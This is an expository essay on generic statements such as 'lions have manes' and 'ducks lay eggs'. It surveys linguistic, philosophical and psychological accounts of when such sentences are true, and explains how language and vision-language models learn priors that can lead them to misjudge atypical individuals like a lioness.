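# Generic Statements in Text and What AI Models Expect of Individual Objects

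## Generic statements and the models that learn from them

A generic statement, or generic, is a sentence that describes a kind of thing without a quantity word such as "all" or "most", and that remains true even though some members of that kind are exceptions. "Birds fly", "lions have manes" and "ducks lay eggs" are generics. Linguists and philosophers have argued about them since the 1970s. Psychologists study how children learn them, and AI researchers now study how language models interpret them.

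Generic statements interest AI researchers partly because models sometimes misapply them to individual objects. When shown a photograph of a lioness and asked, "Does this lion have a mane?", models sometimes answer yes, although the photograph shows that it doesn't. A model that makes this mistake has applied the true statement "lions have manes" to a lion without one. Frank and Allaway (2025), in *VISaGE*, put many questions of this form to models that accept images. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT, answered correctly 91% of the time when the pictured thing was typical of its kind and 53% of the time when it was not. Random guessing would score 50%.

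### Kinds and exceptions

A kind is a category, such as lions or chairs, rather than any one member of it. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) contrasts the generic statement "Dogs are four-legged" with "That dog is four-legged" and "The dogs on my street are four-legged", which are not generic because they are about individual dogs. A kind can be narrow, so a sentence about what chestnut-backed chickadees eat is as generic as one about what animals eat.

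Generics also give no information about how much or how many, unlike sentences with "all", "most" or "some". Someone asked how many tigers are striped can sensibly reply "most tigers are striped", but not "tigers are striped". In *Generics*, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie credits the linguist Greg Carlson with making this observation in 1977.

That leaves room for exceptions, which are members or subgroups of a kind that lack the property the generic ascribes to the kind. Penguins are exceptions to "birds can fly", an example from *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* by Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues. Generics vary a lot in how many exceptions they allow. "Dogs are mammals" seems to allow none, "ravens are black" is accepted despite a few albinos, and "lions have manes" is accepted even though lionesses and cubs make up well over half of all lions. Why people accept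 that last sentence but reject "lions are male" has long been disputed.

A thing is an exception only with respect to some property. Frank and Allaway point out that a cat that has lost a leg is an exception to "cats have four legs" but an ordinary case of "cats have long tails". Similarly, a lioness has no mane but is an ordinary lion in nearly every other way.

Some sentences about kinds don't apply to individuals. "Dinosaurs are extinct" is true of the kind, but a single dinosaur can't be extinct, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular one is an exception. Leslie distinguishes these sentences from ones like "tigers are striped", which generalize over members of the kind. Only the second type can lead a person or model to expect the animal in a picture to have a certain property.

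### How English expresses generics

English has no special form for generics. It uses several ordinary ones, and each of them also serves for talk about particular things:

| Form | Generic | About particular things |
|---|---|---|
| Bare plural | Tigers are striped | Tigers are on the front lawn |
| "A" with a singular noun | A tiger is striped | A tiger is on the front lawn |
| "The" with a singular noun | The dog is a mammal | The lion roared loudly |
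| Mass noun | Milk is white | Milk spilled on the carpet |
| Pronoun | You only live once | You ran a red light back there |

Researchers study the bare plural (a plural noun with no article or quantity word) more than any other form, but not every bare plural is a generic. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) gives the example "Mosquitoes are torturing me." The speaker is complaining about a few mosquitoes in the room and makes no claim about mosquitoes in general.

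Linguists have tests for telling the two readings apart. One is to replace the noun with a broader one and check whether the sentence must still be true. If mosquitoes are torturing me, then insects are torturing me, but it does not follow from "tigers are striped" that animals are striped. Another is to insert "usually", which hardly changes the meaning of "tigers are striped" but badly distorts "tigers are on the front lawn".

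Carlson's explanation was that the reading depends on the predicate. Passing conditions, such as being on the lawn or being drunk, produce the reading about particular individuals, while lasting traits, such as being striped, produce the generic one. This works fairly well for bare plurals but less well for "the". *Generic Generalizations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that "the tiger is intelligent" names a lasting trait, yet when there is a tiger in front of the speaker, the sentence is most naturally understood as being about that tiger.

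According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, no known language marks generics explicitly, so a listener has to work out from context whether a sentence is generic. Rhodes and colleagues list verb tense, the surrounding talk, gesture and intonation among the cues, and preschool children already use such cues. The written text that a language model learns from mixes unlabeled generics with sentences about particular lions, and it lacks the gestures and intonation that help a child.

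### Prevalence and cue validity

Research on generics often uses two quantities, prevalence and cue validity. Prevalence is the share of a kind's members that have a property. Cue validity is the probability that something with the property belongs to the kind. For a kind K and a property F, prevalence is P(F | K) and cue validity is P(K | F).

Prevalence and cue validity can differ widely. In a made-up zoo, four of the ten lions have manes, and none of the thirty other big cats do. The prevalence of manes among the lions is 40%, but the cue validity of a mane is 100% because every big cat with a mane is a lion. All ten lions have paws, a prevalence of 100%, but so do the other thirty cats, so the cue validity of paws is 25%. Cue validity also depends on the comparison group. Widening the group from big cats to mammals adds the zoo's six zebras, which all have manes. Only four of the ten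 maned animals are then lions, so the cue validity of a mane drops to 40%.

Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, measured people's estimates of the two quantities. For prevalence, they asked participants to imagine coming across a duck and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to lay eggs. For cue validity, they asked participants to imagine a bird that lays eggs and rate, from −3 to +3, how likely it was to be a duck. They took the comparison category ("a bird") from other participants' answers, and naming it affected the ratings. With toys as the comparison category, wearing dresses had a cue validity of 2.00 for dolls, compared with 0.47 in an earlier study that named no category.

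Their ratings for real sentences varied as widely as the numbers in the zoo. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" got a prevalence of about 24 and a cue validity of 2.26. "Dogs are mammals" got about 86 and 0.54, and "Lions have manes" got 60 and 2.23.

That 60 is surprisingly high, because far fewer than half of all lions have manes. Ryu and colleagues expected something like it. They had chosen to ask about a lion one might encounter, not about the percentage of the world's lions, and most of the lions people encounter are in pictures, where manes are very common. (They suggest checking this with an internet image search.) So the rating may not reflect a false belief about lion biology. It does show that what someone expects of the next lion can be well above the true prevalence if the lions they have seen were a skewed sample, and the same could easily happen to a model.

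### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly speaking it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference is unimportant here.) The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, its weights. Training sets those numbers, roughly as follows:

1. The training program gives the model a passage from a book or a web page, and at each point the model computes probabilities for the next word.
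2. The program compares these with the word that the passage actually contains. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks.
3. The program shifts all the weights slightly in whatever direction would have made the error smaller.
4. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

Before training, a model is no more likely to follow "lions have" with "manes" than with "carburettors". Each training passage in which "manes" comes next raises its probability, while passages with "lions have been" or "lions have cubs" raise the probability of other words. Because the model represents the word "lion" by a list of numbers that it reuses wherever the word appears, "the lion shook his mane" and "a lion's mane darkens with age" also strengthen the link between lions and manes. Training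 does not separate the effect of true generics from the effect of stories about particular lions.

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe generics as common in training text. Researchers have extracted enough of them from three existing bodies of text to build a collection called GenericsKB, which *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) describes. Rhodes and colleagues report that people in conversation use generics more about animals than about manufactured objects, so training text probably contains more generics about lions than about kettles.

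When someone asks a model a yes/no question, the model answers by the same procedure. The question is the text so far, and the answer is the next word. Researchers can even skip the written answer and read off the probabilities. Padmanabhan and colleagues do this with the formula

$$p_{\text{rel}}(\text{Yes}) = \frac{\sum_{l \in \text{YES}} p(l \mid Q, C)}{\sum_{l \in \text{YES} \cup \text{NO}} p(l \mid Q, C)}$$

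where *Q* is the question, *C* is the context (a picture or some text), and YES and NO are sets of spellings such as "Yes" and "yes". If the spellings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.45 and those of "no" have 0.15, the relative probability of yes is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. The remaining 0.40, spread over all other words, drops out.

When a model is asked "Does this lion have a mane?" about a lioness, the word "lion" carries the association with manes from the training passages, because next-word training does not provide a separate "lion" for the individual animal. The model can still answer correctly. It has also learned from a great deal of text about particular animals, in which "this lion" followed by a description of a female goes with no mane, so the rest of the context can outweigh the association. The association is one of several influences on the answer, and its strength has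 to be measured by experiment.

### Adding images

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Training one from scratch typically requires hundreds to thousands of graphics processors and hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Many developers therefore start from an existing language model and add the ability to process images.

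The added parts are an image encoder and a connector. The encoder is a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a common design does this by cutting the picture into small patches and processing those. The connector converts the encoder's output into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture as extra words in front of the question and predicts the next word as before. The developers tune the combined model on images paired with matching text, so that it learns to produce the matching caption for a photograph.

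Developers differ in how much of the system they change during this tuning. In Frozen, an early model of this type from 2021, the developers trained the image encoder and the connector but left the language model's 7 billion weights unchanged. The developers of MiniGPT-4 took both the encoder and the language model ready-made and trained only the connector, first on about 5 million image-text pairs, which took four processors around ten hours, and then briefly on a small, carefully chosen set of instructions and answers. Others then adjust the language model as well. In all these cases the language model is trained on text before it receives any images, so whatever it learned about lions and manes is already in its weights. LLaVA-NeXT is a model of this type, and the version that Frank and Allaway tested contains a text model called Mistral 7B.

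Training on images also affects what models expect. Frank and Allaway argue that because the pictures and texts in the tuning data match, models come to treat any picture they are given as relevant to the question. If photographs of lions on the web mostly show manes, as Ryu and colleagues suggest, a model trained on web images can learn to associate the look of a lion with a mane from the images alone. Some models have no separate text stage. Bordes and colleagues describe one, Chameleon, whose developers trained it from the start on a mix of text, images and code. In such a model, it is even harder to tell where a given expectation came from.

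### Priors

Such an expectation is usually called a prior, meaning what a model expects before it takes the evidence, here the image, into account. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a black swan. Someone who ignores the picture and relies on general knowledge will say the swan is white. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses the term for any regularity that a model has learned from its training data and that biases its answers. This includes both knowledge about the usual attributes of objects and purely visual habits, such as expecting common poses and layouts.

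Unlike a generic, which is a sentence people can judge true or false, a prior is a tilt in the model's probabilities, and it can exist even if nobody ever wrote the sentence down. A model can reasonably rely on the prior that lions in pictures usually have manes when a photograph is dark or a tree hides the animal's head. The prior does harm when the model follows it even though the picture is clear.

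This is hard to detect with ordinary pictures. Suppose two models are asked whether the lion in a photograph has a mane, and one detects the mane in the image while the other relies only on the word "lion". If the photograph shows a male with a full mane, both will correctly answer yes. If it shows a lioness, the first will answer no and the second will still answer yes.

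## Ducks lay eggs: what makes a generic statement true

Most people accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female". Yet Leslie (2012) points out in *Generics Articulate Default Generalizations* that female ducks outnumber egg-laying ducks, because some females are immature or infertile. Prevalence is a poor guide to other generics too. About 1% of ticks carry Lyme disease and very few mosquitoes carry malaria, but "ticks carry Lyme disease" and "mosquitoes carry malaria" both sound true. "Books are paperbacks" sounds wrong, although more than 80% of books are paperbacks.

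People's judgments of generic statements can't all be explained by mistakes about the numbers, though someone who grew up with newspaper warnings about ticks might think that most of them are infected. Leslie and three psychologists, Amanda Brandone, Andrei Cimpian and Susan Gelman, tested this with several animals. The adults in their study understood that about as many birds are female as lay eggs, and that about as many lions are male as have manes. They were still far more likely to accept "birds lay eggs" than "birds are female", and "lions have manes" than "lions are male".

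### A silent quantity word

Sentences with "all" or "most" are easy to analyze. "All ducks lay eggs" is true if every duck is in the set of egg-layers. In 1977 Carlson argued that no quantity word could capture what a generic means, and he treated "ducks" in "ducks lay eggs" as the name of a kind. Most linguists later settled on a different analysis, which Manfred Krifka and colleagues (Carlson among them) set out in a 1995 survey. On this analysis a generic contains an unpronounced quantity word, which linguists write as Gen:

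$$\text{Gen}\,x:\ \text{duck}(x)\ [\text{lays eggs}(x)]$$

The part before the brackets picks out the things the sentence generalizes about, and the part in brackets gives the property. "Most ducks lay eggs" has the same structure, with "most" in place of Gen. Defining Gen is the hard part.

If Gen meant "most", "ducks lay eggs" would be false and "books are paperbacks" would be true. In the 1990s, Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Jeffry Pelletier developed a more careful proposal, that Gen means something like "all normal". "Tigers are striped" is then true if each tiger would have stripes in the circumstances most normal for that tiger. Albino tigers don't make the statement false, because in more normal circumstances they would not have been albinos.

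Male ducks are a problem for the proposal. Leslie (2007) objects in *Generics and the Structure of the Mind* that a male duck who never lays an egg is perfectly normal, and that he would lay one only in very abnormal circumstances. Mosquitoes are an even bigger problem. Fewer than 1% of them carry the West Nile virus, and a normal mosquito is free of it, so the proposal implies that, if anything, "mosquitoes don't carry the West Nile virus" should be true.

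### Talking only about the females

Pelletier and Asher responded to the duck example by suggesting that someone who says "ducks lay eggs" is talking only about female ducks. They allowed this narrowing as long as the smaller group is a natural subkind of the larger one, as female ducks seem to be.

Leslie objects that this makes far too many sentences true. If "ducks" can be narrowed to female ducks, "ducks lay eggs and are female" should be true, but nobody accepts it. Males are as natural a subkind as females, so a speaker could also narrow the group to males and truthfully say "ducks don't lay eggs". Poodles are a natural subkind of dogs, so "dogs are poodles" should be true as well. The proposal needs a rule that lets "lay eggs" narrow the group but not "are female", and naturalness doesn't provide one. Narrowing helps with the mosquitoes only if the group is limited to the infected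 ones, and then almost any generic with a single true instance would be true.

### Comparing probabilities

The linguist Ariel Cohen, also in the 1990s, proposed a rule that treats "lay eggs" and "are female" differently by considering the alternatives to each property. The alternatives to laying eggs include bearing live young, and the alternative to being female is being male. On what Cohen calls the absolute reading, a generic is true if, among members of the kind that have either the property or one of its alternatives, more than half have the property.

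If a flock has 100 ducks, of which 50 are female and 45 lay eggs, only those 45 produce young in any of the listed ways. All 45 do so by laying eggs, so the probability is 1 and "ducks lay eggs" is true. All 100 ducks are male or female, and 50 are female, so the probability of being female is 0.5. "Ducks are female" is false because the probability must be more than 0.5. Cohen explains the mosquito example with a relative reading, on which a generic is true if the property is more probable in the kind than in comparable kinds taken together. A random mosquito is more likely to carry malaria than a random insect, so "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true on this reading.

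If a generic is true when it holds for more than half of a kind, one extra female in an evenly split population would make "ducks are female" true. More than 80% of chickens are hens, yet people reject "chickens are female". Cohen therefore required the majority to hold within every salient division of a kind, such as its males and its females. "Chickens are female" then fails because no male chicken is female. But the requirement also rules out "lions have manes", which people accept, because no lioness has a mane. Leslie considers this a decisive fault.

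She also gives counterexamples to the relative reading. Three-legged dogs survive with human help, while three-legged wolves and foxes usually don't, so on this reading "dogs are three-legged" should be true. Or suppose that fleas carried the West Nile virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and then multiplied until they vastly outnumbered all other insects. A random mosquito would no longer be more likely than a random insect to carry the virus, so on this reading "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" would become false just because there were more fleas.

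Those examples count against Cohen's formulas, but a different formula might handle them. Kochari, van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, argue that statistical accounts have a bad reputation mostly because of the simple majority rule. They keep the idea that people judge a generic against alternatives, both other properties and other groups, and base their own formula on psychological theories of how people learn associations.

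### Default generalizations

Leslie drew a more radical conclusion. Young children use generics well before they use words like "all" and "most", which would be very strange if generics had the more complicated meaning. In a 2002 study, Hollander, Gelman and Star asked three-year-olds questions such as "are all fires hot?", "are some fires hot?" and "are fires hot?". The children answered all three forms the way four-year-olds and adults answered the generic form. But they answered "all" and "some" questions correctly when asked about four crayons in front of them.

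Leslie proposes that people have a basic way of generalizing before they can talk. Twelve-month-old infants already extend what they learn from a few examples to a whole category. Generics express the results of this default process, and speakers need a word such as "all" only when they want the listener to generalize in some other way. This would also explain why no known language has a spoken word for Gen.

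According to Leslie, the default process responds differently to different types of property. A characteristic property is one that people see as part of what the kind is, not just as common in it. Her main examples are how an animal reproduces, how it feeds its young and the physical features that identify it. A striking property is dangerous or appalling, something people would want to be warned about.

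Whether a generic statement is true also depends on the kind of exceptions it has. A healthy tick is a negative counterinstance to "ticks carry Lyme disease" because it simply lacks the disease. A hardcover is a positive counterinstance to "books are paperbacks" because it has an equally noticeable property instead of being a paperback.

Ralston, in *Reconceptualising the Psychological Theory of Generics*, quotes the conditions that Leslie arrived at in 2008. A generic is true if all its exceptions are negative and one of the following holds:

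- The property is of a characteristic type for the kind, and some members have it. (For artifacts and social kinds, it has to be the kind's function or purpose.)
- The property is striking, some members have it, and the others are disposed to have it.
- Almost all members have the property.

These conditions give the right answers for ducks. "Ducks lay eggs" is true because laying eggs is how ducks reproduce, and males simply don't do it. "Ducks are female" is false because the exceptions are male, which is a positive property. For the same reasons, "lions have manes" is true and "lions are male" is false. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true because malaria is striking and the uninfected mosquitoes could carry it.

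Cardinals are a harder case. Leslie counts "cardinals are red" as true, but female cardinals are mostly brown, and brown seems to be an alternative color, not just the absence of red. She could reply that dull brown isn't as noticeable as red, but then her account would depend heavily on what people happen to notice.

Experiments with made-up animals support the idea that a generic's content affects whether people accept it. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) told participants what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers, and also told some of them that the feathers were poisonous to the touch. When the percentage was low, participants were more likely to accept "Lorches have purple feathers" if the feathers were poisonous. They almost never accepted generics about accidental properties, such as muddy feathers or broken legs, unless a strong majority of lorches had the property.

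For real kinds, Sandeep Prasada and colleagues (2013) distinguished seven types of generic. The examples here illustrate the types:

| Type | Example | Members with the property | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-definitional | Dogs are mammals | All | True |
| Majority characteristic | Tigers are striped | Nearly all | True |
| Minority characteristic | Lions have manes | A minority | True |
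| Majority statistical | Barns are red | Most | True |
| Striking | Mosquitoes carry malaria | Very few | True |
| Majority false | Canadians are right-handed | Most | False |
| Minority false | Novels are mystery novels | A minority | False |

Prasada and colleagues found that participants accepted the striking generics much more readily than the majority false ones, although they estimated that the striking properties were far less prevalent. Cue validity can't explain this, because it was the same on average for both types. Participants also agreed that being striped is one aspect of being a tiger, but not that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. So people can accept two generics equally readily and still think the properties are connected to their kinds in different ways.

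The ratings were less clear-cut than the last column of the table. On a scale from −3 (definitely false) to +3 (definitely true), "birds have wings" averaged 2.63, "books are paperbacks" 0.21 and "Canadians are right-handed" −0.50. Even "novels are mystery novels" averaged 0.04. Ralston thinks that sentence is plainly false, and that a theory of meaning shouldn't try to match such ratings. He thinks Leslie has described the shortcuts people use to judge generics, not what generics mean. It would be odd, for instance, if the truth of a sentence about mosquitoes depended on how frightening people find a disease. This seems like a good objection to Leslie's conditions as a theory of meaning, but not as a prediction of which sentences people will say and accept.

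### An unknown threshold

In *The Language of Generalization*, Tessler and Goodman (2019) return to prevalence and try to explain the same judgments without a list of special properties. "Some" and "most" have fixed thresholds, so "some ducks lay eggs" requires a prevalence above 0 and "most ducks lay eggs" one above 0.5. In their model, a generic also requires the prevalence *p* to exceed a threshold θ, but the meaning of the sentence doesn't fix θ. The threshold for "tall" varies in a similar way, since a height that is tall for a person isn't tall for a building.

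The model starts with a listener who hears a generic about an unfamiliar kind, such as "wugs lay eggs":

1. Before hearing it, the listener has a prior probability P(*p*) for each possible prevalence, based on how common the property is in other kinds.
2. The listener has no idea where the threshold is, so every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. The generic is true only if *p* is greater than θ. For a given *p*, the chance that a random θ falls below it is *p* itself. A prevalence of 0.5 beats half of all thresholds, and a prevalence of 1 beats practically all of them.
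4. The listener therefore multiplies each prior probability by *p*, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols:

$$L(p \mid \text{generic}) \;\propto\; P(p)\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[p>\theta]\,d\theta \;=\; P(p)\cdot p$$

Suppose the listener thinks that no members lay eggs in 70% of animal kinds, half the members do in 25% of kinds, and all members do in the remaining 5%. These numbers are only for illustration.

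| Prevalence | Prior | Prior × prevalence | Belief after the generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The products add up to 0.175, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The listener now thinks that half of wugs probably lay eggs. That number comes from what the listener already knew about how animals reproduce, since the sentence didn't contain it.

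The second half of the model is a speaker who knows the true prevalence and can either say the generic or stay silent. Silence leaves the listener with the prior. The speaker compares how much probability the listener would give to the true prevalence in each case. For ducks the true prevalence is about 0.5, and the listener gives this a probability of 0.71 after the generic and 0.25 after silence. In the simplest version, the speaker chooses the generic with probability 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.25), or about 0.74, which Tessler and Goodman treat as the degree to which people endorse the sentence. This version sets λ, which controls how strongly the speaker favors the better option, to 1. Raising λ to 2 gives about 0.89.

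In nearly every animal kind about half the members are female, so the prior for "ducks are female" is already concentrated at 0.5, and the generic leaves it there. Saying the sentence is as good as staying silent, so the endorsement is 0.5. On this account, the listener learns nothing from the sentence, though it isn't false. The prediction fits the data fairly well, because Prasada and colleagues found that people rate "robins are female" as neither clearly true nor clearly false.

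With a little algebra, the simplest version of the model reduces to one line. If *p̄* is the average prevalence across the kinds in the prior, then

$$\text{endorsement} = \frac{p}{p + \bar{p}}$$

which is above one half exactly when the property is more common in this kind than in the average kind. If 5% of mosquitoes carried malaria and the average for animals was 0.5%, the endorsement would be about 0.91. "Kangaroos have spots" does badly even if 5% of kangaroos have them, because spots are common in other animals and the listener would expect nearly all kangaroos to be spotted. "Sharks don't eat people" comes out slightly below one half although about 95% of sharks don't, since the figure for other animals is closer to 100%. (Tessler and Goodman get about 0.4 for this sentence with their own settings.)

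This is very close to Cohen's relative reading, but it avoids the problem with the fleas because the prior is over kinds, so fleas count as one kind however many there are. The three-legged dogs are still a problem. If three legs are more common in dogs than in the average animal, the formula supports "dogs are three-legged", and the model avoids this result only if people don't expect the difference. "Books are paperbacks" may also be a problem, depending on what people compare books with. Few things other than books are paperbacks, so most comparisons would raise the endorsement.

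For Tessler and Goodman, *p* is the probability someone assigns to the next member of the kind having the property, which can differ from the proportion of members so far that have it. Cohen imagined a Supreme Court on which all nine justices happened to have even social security numbers. "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" still sounds false, and the model can explain this because nobody would think the next justice's number was more likely to be even than odd.

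Tessler and Goodman allow that a property's dangerousness may also affect how people judge a generic, by raising their estimates of the property's prevalence, a possibility Leslie had mentioned. They deny only that danger needs a separate condition.

### The percentage or the comparison

Research so far has not settled how much weight people give to a property's prevalence in the kind itself (absolute prevalence) and how much to its prevalence compared with other kinds (relative prevalence). Ryu and colleagues found that the weight of prevalence and cue validity shifts with the context. In *Why boys cry and don't cry*, Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026) propose that people compare the kind with an alternative category by default, and rely on absolute prevalence only when no alternative comes to mind. The threshold that the evidence must meet then depends on what the generic states and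 implies, and on the context.

The same paper, which is theoretical, also distinguishes generics that describe from generics that prescribe. "Boys don't cry" can be a rule about how boys ought to behave. Someone who rejects the rule may call the sentence false, even though truth isn't really the issue.

The three researchers and Walter Schaeken then tested several theories in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026). They analyzed the answers of 175 Belgian psychology students, who read about pairs of alien groups. In each trial, a table showed how many of the 180 aliens in each group had some feature. The student then rated how justifiable a generic such as "Toabos sleep under trees" was as a conclusion, from −3 to +3. About 25%, 50% or 75% of the group named in the generic had the feature. The share in the other group was about the same, or about 20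 percentage points higher or lower. Half of the features were dangerous.

Absolute prevalence dominated. The average rating was −1.31 when a quarter of the group had the feature, −0.16 when half did and 1.40 when three quarters did. Relative prevalence had a much smaller effect, from −0.15 when the feature was more common in the other group to 0.11 when it was less common there. Absolute prevalence alone accounted for 66% of the variation in the ratings. None of the four comparative formulas that Hermans and colleagues tested accounted for more than 7%. One of these was a formula by van Rooij and Schulz:

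$$\frac{P(f \mid G) - P(f \mid G')}{1 - P(f \mid G')} \times \text{Value}(f)$$

Here *f* is the feature, *G* is the target group and *G′* is the other group. Value(*f*) is 1 for a neutral feature and higher for a dangerous one. If 75% of *G* and 55% of *G′* have the feature, the first part is 0.20 / 0.45, or about 0.44. If 95% of *G′* have it instead, the first part is negative, so the formula predicts that people will reject the generic, but the students mostly did not reject it.

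Danger made a significant difference only when about half of the group had the feature, not at 25% or 75%. At about half, generics about dangerous features averaged −0.09 and generics about harmless ones −0.23. Hermans and colleagues suggest that people look for other considerations when they can't judge a generic from the percentage alone. The effect is small, and the interaction between danger and prevalence narrowly missed significance when they left out 28 students who had guessed part of what the study was about. The result also conflicts with the lorch experiments, where danger helped most at low prevalence. One possible reason is that each student saw every combination of percentages, which may have drawn attention to the numbers and away from the danger.

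These results count against the idea that people always compare groups first, but perhaps only weakly. The 20-point gap was modest, and Hermans and colleagues say that relative prevalence might have a stronger effect with larger gaps. The lowest prevalence they used was around 25%, far above the figure for malaria in mosquitoes. They also did not test Tessler and Goodman's model, in which people compare a group with everything they know about a property rather than with one other group in a table.

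People know things about ducks that the students didn't know about the alien groups. A harmless feature shared by half of the aliens received an average rating slightly below the midpoint, while people readily accept "ducks lay eggs" even though at most half of ducks lay them. The students didn't know whether sleeping under trees was part of being a Toabo, and they knew about only one other group. People know that ducks reproduce by laying eggs and that many other animals never lay eggs. Leslie's explanation relies on the first piece of knowledge, and Tessler and Goodman's on the second.

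## From ducks to one duck: what people infer about a single member

Someone who knows that ducks lay eggs may or may not conclude that a duck called Quacky lays eggs. The conclusion follows from "All ducks lay eggs", but not from "Ducks lay eggs", which is true even if Quacky is male.

People often draw conclusions like this anyway, usually with good reason. A default inference is the conclusion that an individual has a property because its kind does, unless there is evidence against it. Given "tigers have stripes" and "Tiggy is a tiger", it is sensible to conclude that Tiggy has stripes, and to drop that conclusion if Tiggy turns out to be an albino. Pelletier and Asher thought that any theory of generics should account for this pattern. The conclusion is nearly always right for tigers but wrong at least half the time for ducks.

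### Quacky the duck

Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2009), in *Generics, prevalence, and default inferences*, tested whether people draw the conclusion in both types of case. They told 29 online volunteers, for example, that "Quacky is a duck" and asked them to rate the statement "Quacky lays eggs" from −3 (confident it's false) to +3 (confident it's true), with 0 meaning "I couldn't possibly tell". The names didn't indicate the animals' sex, and this part of the experiment included no generics. In another part, the same volunteers agreed or disagreed with the generics themselves. A separate group of 17 people estimated what percentage of each kind had each property.

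| Type of generic | Example | Estimated prevalence | Mean confidence about one member | Answers above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority characteristic | Dogs have tails | 92% | 2.6 | 97% |
| Minority characteristic | Lions have manes | 64% | 1.7 | 74% |
| Majority statistical | Cars have radios | 70% | 1.5 | 72% |
| Striking | Pit bulls maul children | 33% | 0.7 | 53% |
| Majority false | Canadians are right-handed | 60% | 0.6 | 36% |
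| Minority false | Rooms are round | 17% | −0.3 | 13% |

Someone who thinks about half of ducks lay eggs and knows nothing else about Quacky should answer 0. But the volunteers were fairly confident about properties of this type.

The volunteers did not rely on prevalence alone, since the confidence column clearly departs from the prevalence column in two places. They were much more confident about minority characteristic properties than about majority false ones, although the estimated prevalences were similar (64% and 60%). They were about equally confident about striking and majority false properties, although the striking ones had barely half the estimated prevalence. In both comparisons, they were more confident about the type with true generics than its prevalence would suggest.

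Khemlani and colleagues also split the answers by whether the volunteer had accepted the matching generic. Volunteers who accepted a striking generic, such as "ticks carry Lyme disease", judged the property true of a particular member 65% of the time, compared with 15% for those who rejected the generic. For minority characteristic generics the figures were 85% and 23%, though very few volunteers rejected these generics.

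This division doesn't separate belief in the generic from belief about prevalence. People who accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" may also think that more ticks carry it than people who reject the statement do, and the prevalence estimates came from a different group. In a 2012 paper, the same three researchers reported that agreement with the generic predicted judgments about individuals beyond what estimated prevalence or cue validity could predict.

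The experiment also tested Pelletier and Asher's females-only reading of "ducks lay eggs". People who understood the sentence that way would have no reason to conclude that Quacky lays eggs without knowing Quacky's sex. Pelletier and Asher had suggested this inference as a test and mentioned that many speakers hesitate over it. But volunteers who accepted "ducks lay eggs" agreed 83% of the time that Quacky lays eggs. They were much less willing to say that a particular animal was female, although only female ducks lay eggs.

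People seem more hesitant to apply a generic statement to an individual when it describes a danger they have only just heard of. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, describes experiments in which Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues told children and adults about made-up creatures. Some heard that "glippets love to play with toys" and others that "glippets love to play with fire". Both age groups were less willing to apply the statement about fire to a new glippet, and they gave up on it more easily after meeting exceptions.

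Neufeld and colleagues suggest that hearers expect the danger to be less common because they know people say such things about a kind even when few of its members are dangerous. That fits the low average confidence about ticks and pit bulls, but not the 65% among people who accepted the generic. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found that danger does make people more willing to accept a new generic, but that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

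### From a few lorches to nearly all of them

Quacky's case depends on what people already know about ducks. The lorch experiments of Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman removed that knowledge. They also compared what people need in order to accept a generic with what they conclude from one, by giving different participants one of two tasks:

- In the truth task, participants judged "Lorches have purple feathers" after reading that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had them.
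- In the implication task, participants read "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them.

Participants in the implication task gave an average of about 96%. In the truth task, people accepted the generic at an average of about 69%, and sometimes at 10% or 30%. For sentences with "most", the two averages were almost the same, about 77% and 78%. Cimpian and colleagues concluded that people accept generics on little evidence but draw strong conclusions from them, and that this asymmetry is specific to generics.

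A chain of speakers could inflate a belief in this way. Suppose a birdwatcher finds that 30 out of 100 lorches have purple feathers, considers the sentence "lorches have purple feathers" true, and says it to a friend. The friend has never seen a lorch and concludes that nearly all of them have purple feathers. When the friend hears that a lorch has landed in the garden, they confidently expect it to have purple feathers, while the birdwatcher would put the chance at 30%. The friend then repeats the sentence to other people, who draw the same conclusion. Nobody has said anything the birdwatcher would call false. Most of the inflation happens in the first conversation, and later speakers spread the belief without inflating it much further.

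Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) found the same asymmetry for generics about social groups, and they point out that the asymmetry could help explain how stereotypes spread. Something similar may happen with research findings. In *Generics in science communication*, participants judged scientific conclusions written as generics to be more generalizable but less credible than conclusions in the past tense.

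How strongly people expect a single member to have a property after hearing a generic statement probably depends on the property. In Tessler and Goodman's model, "wugs lay eggs" implied that only about half of wugs do. Members of a species tend to share a color, though, so "lorches have purple feathers" suggests that nearly all lorches do.

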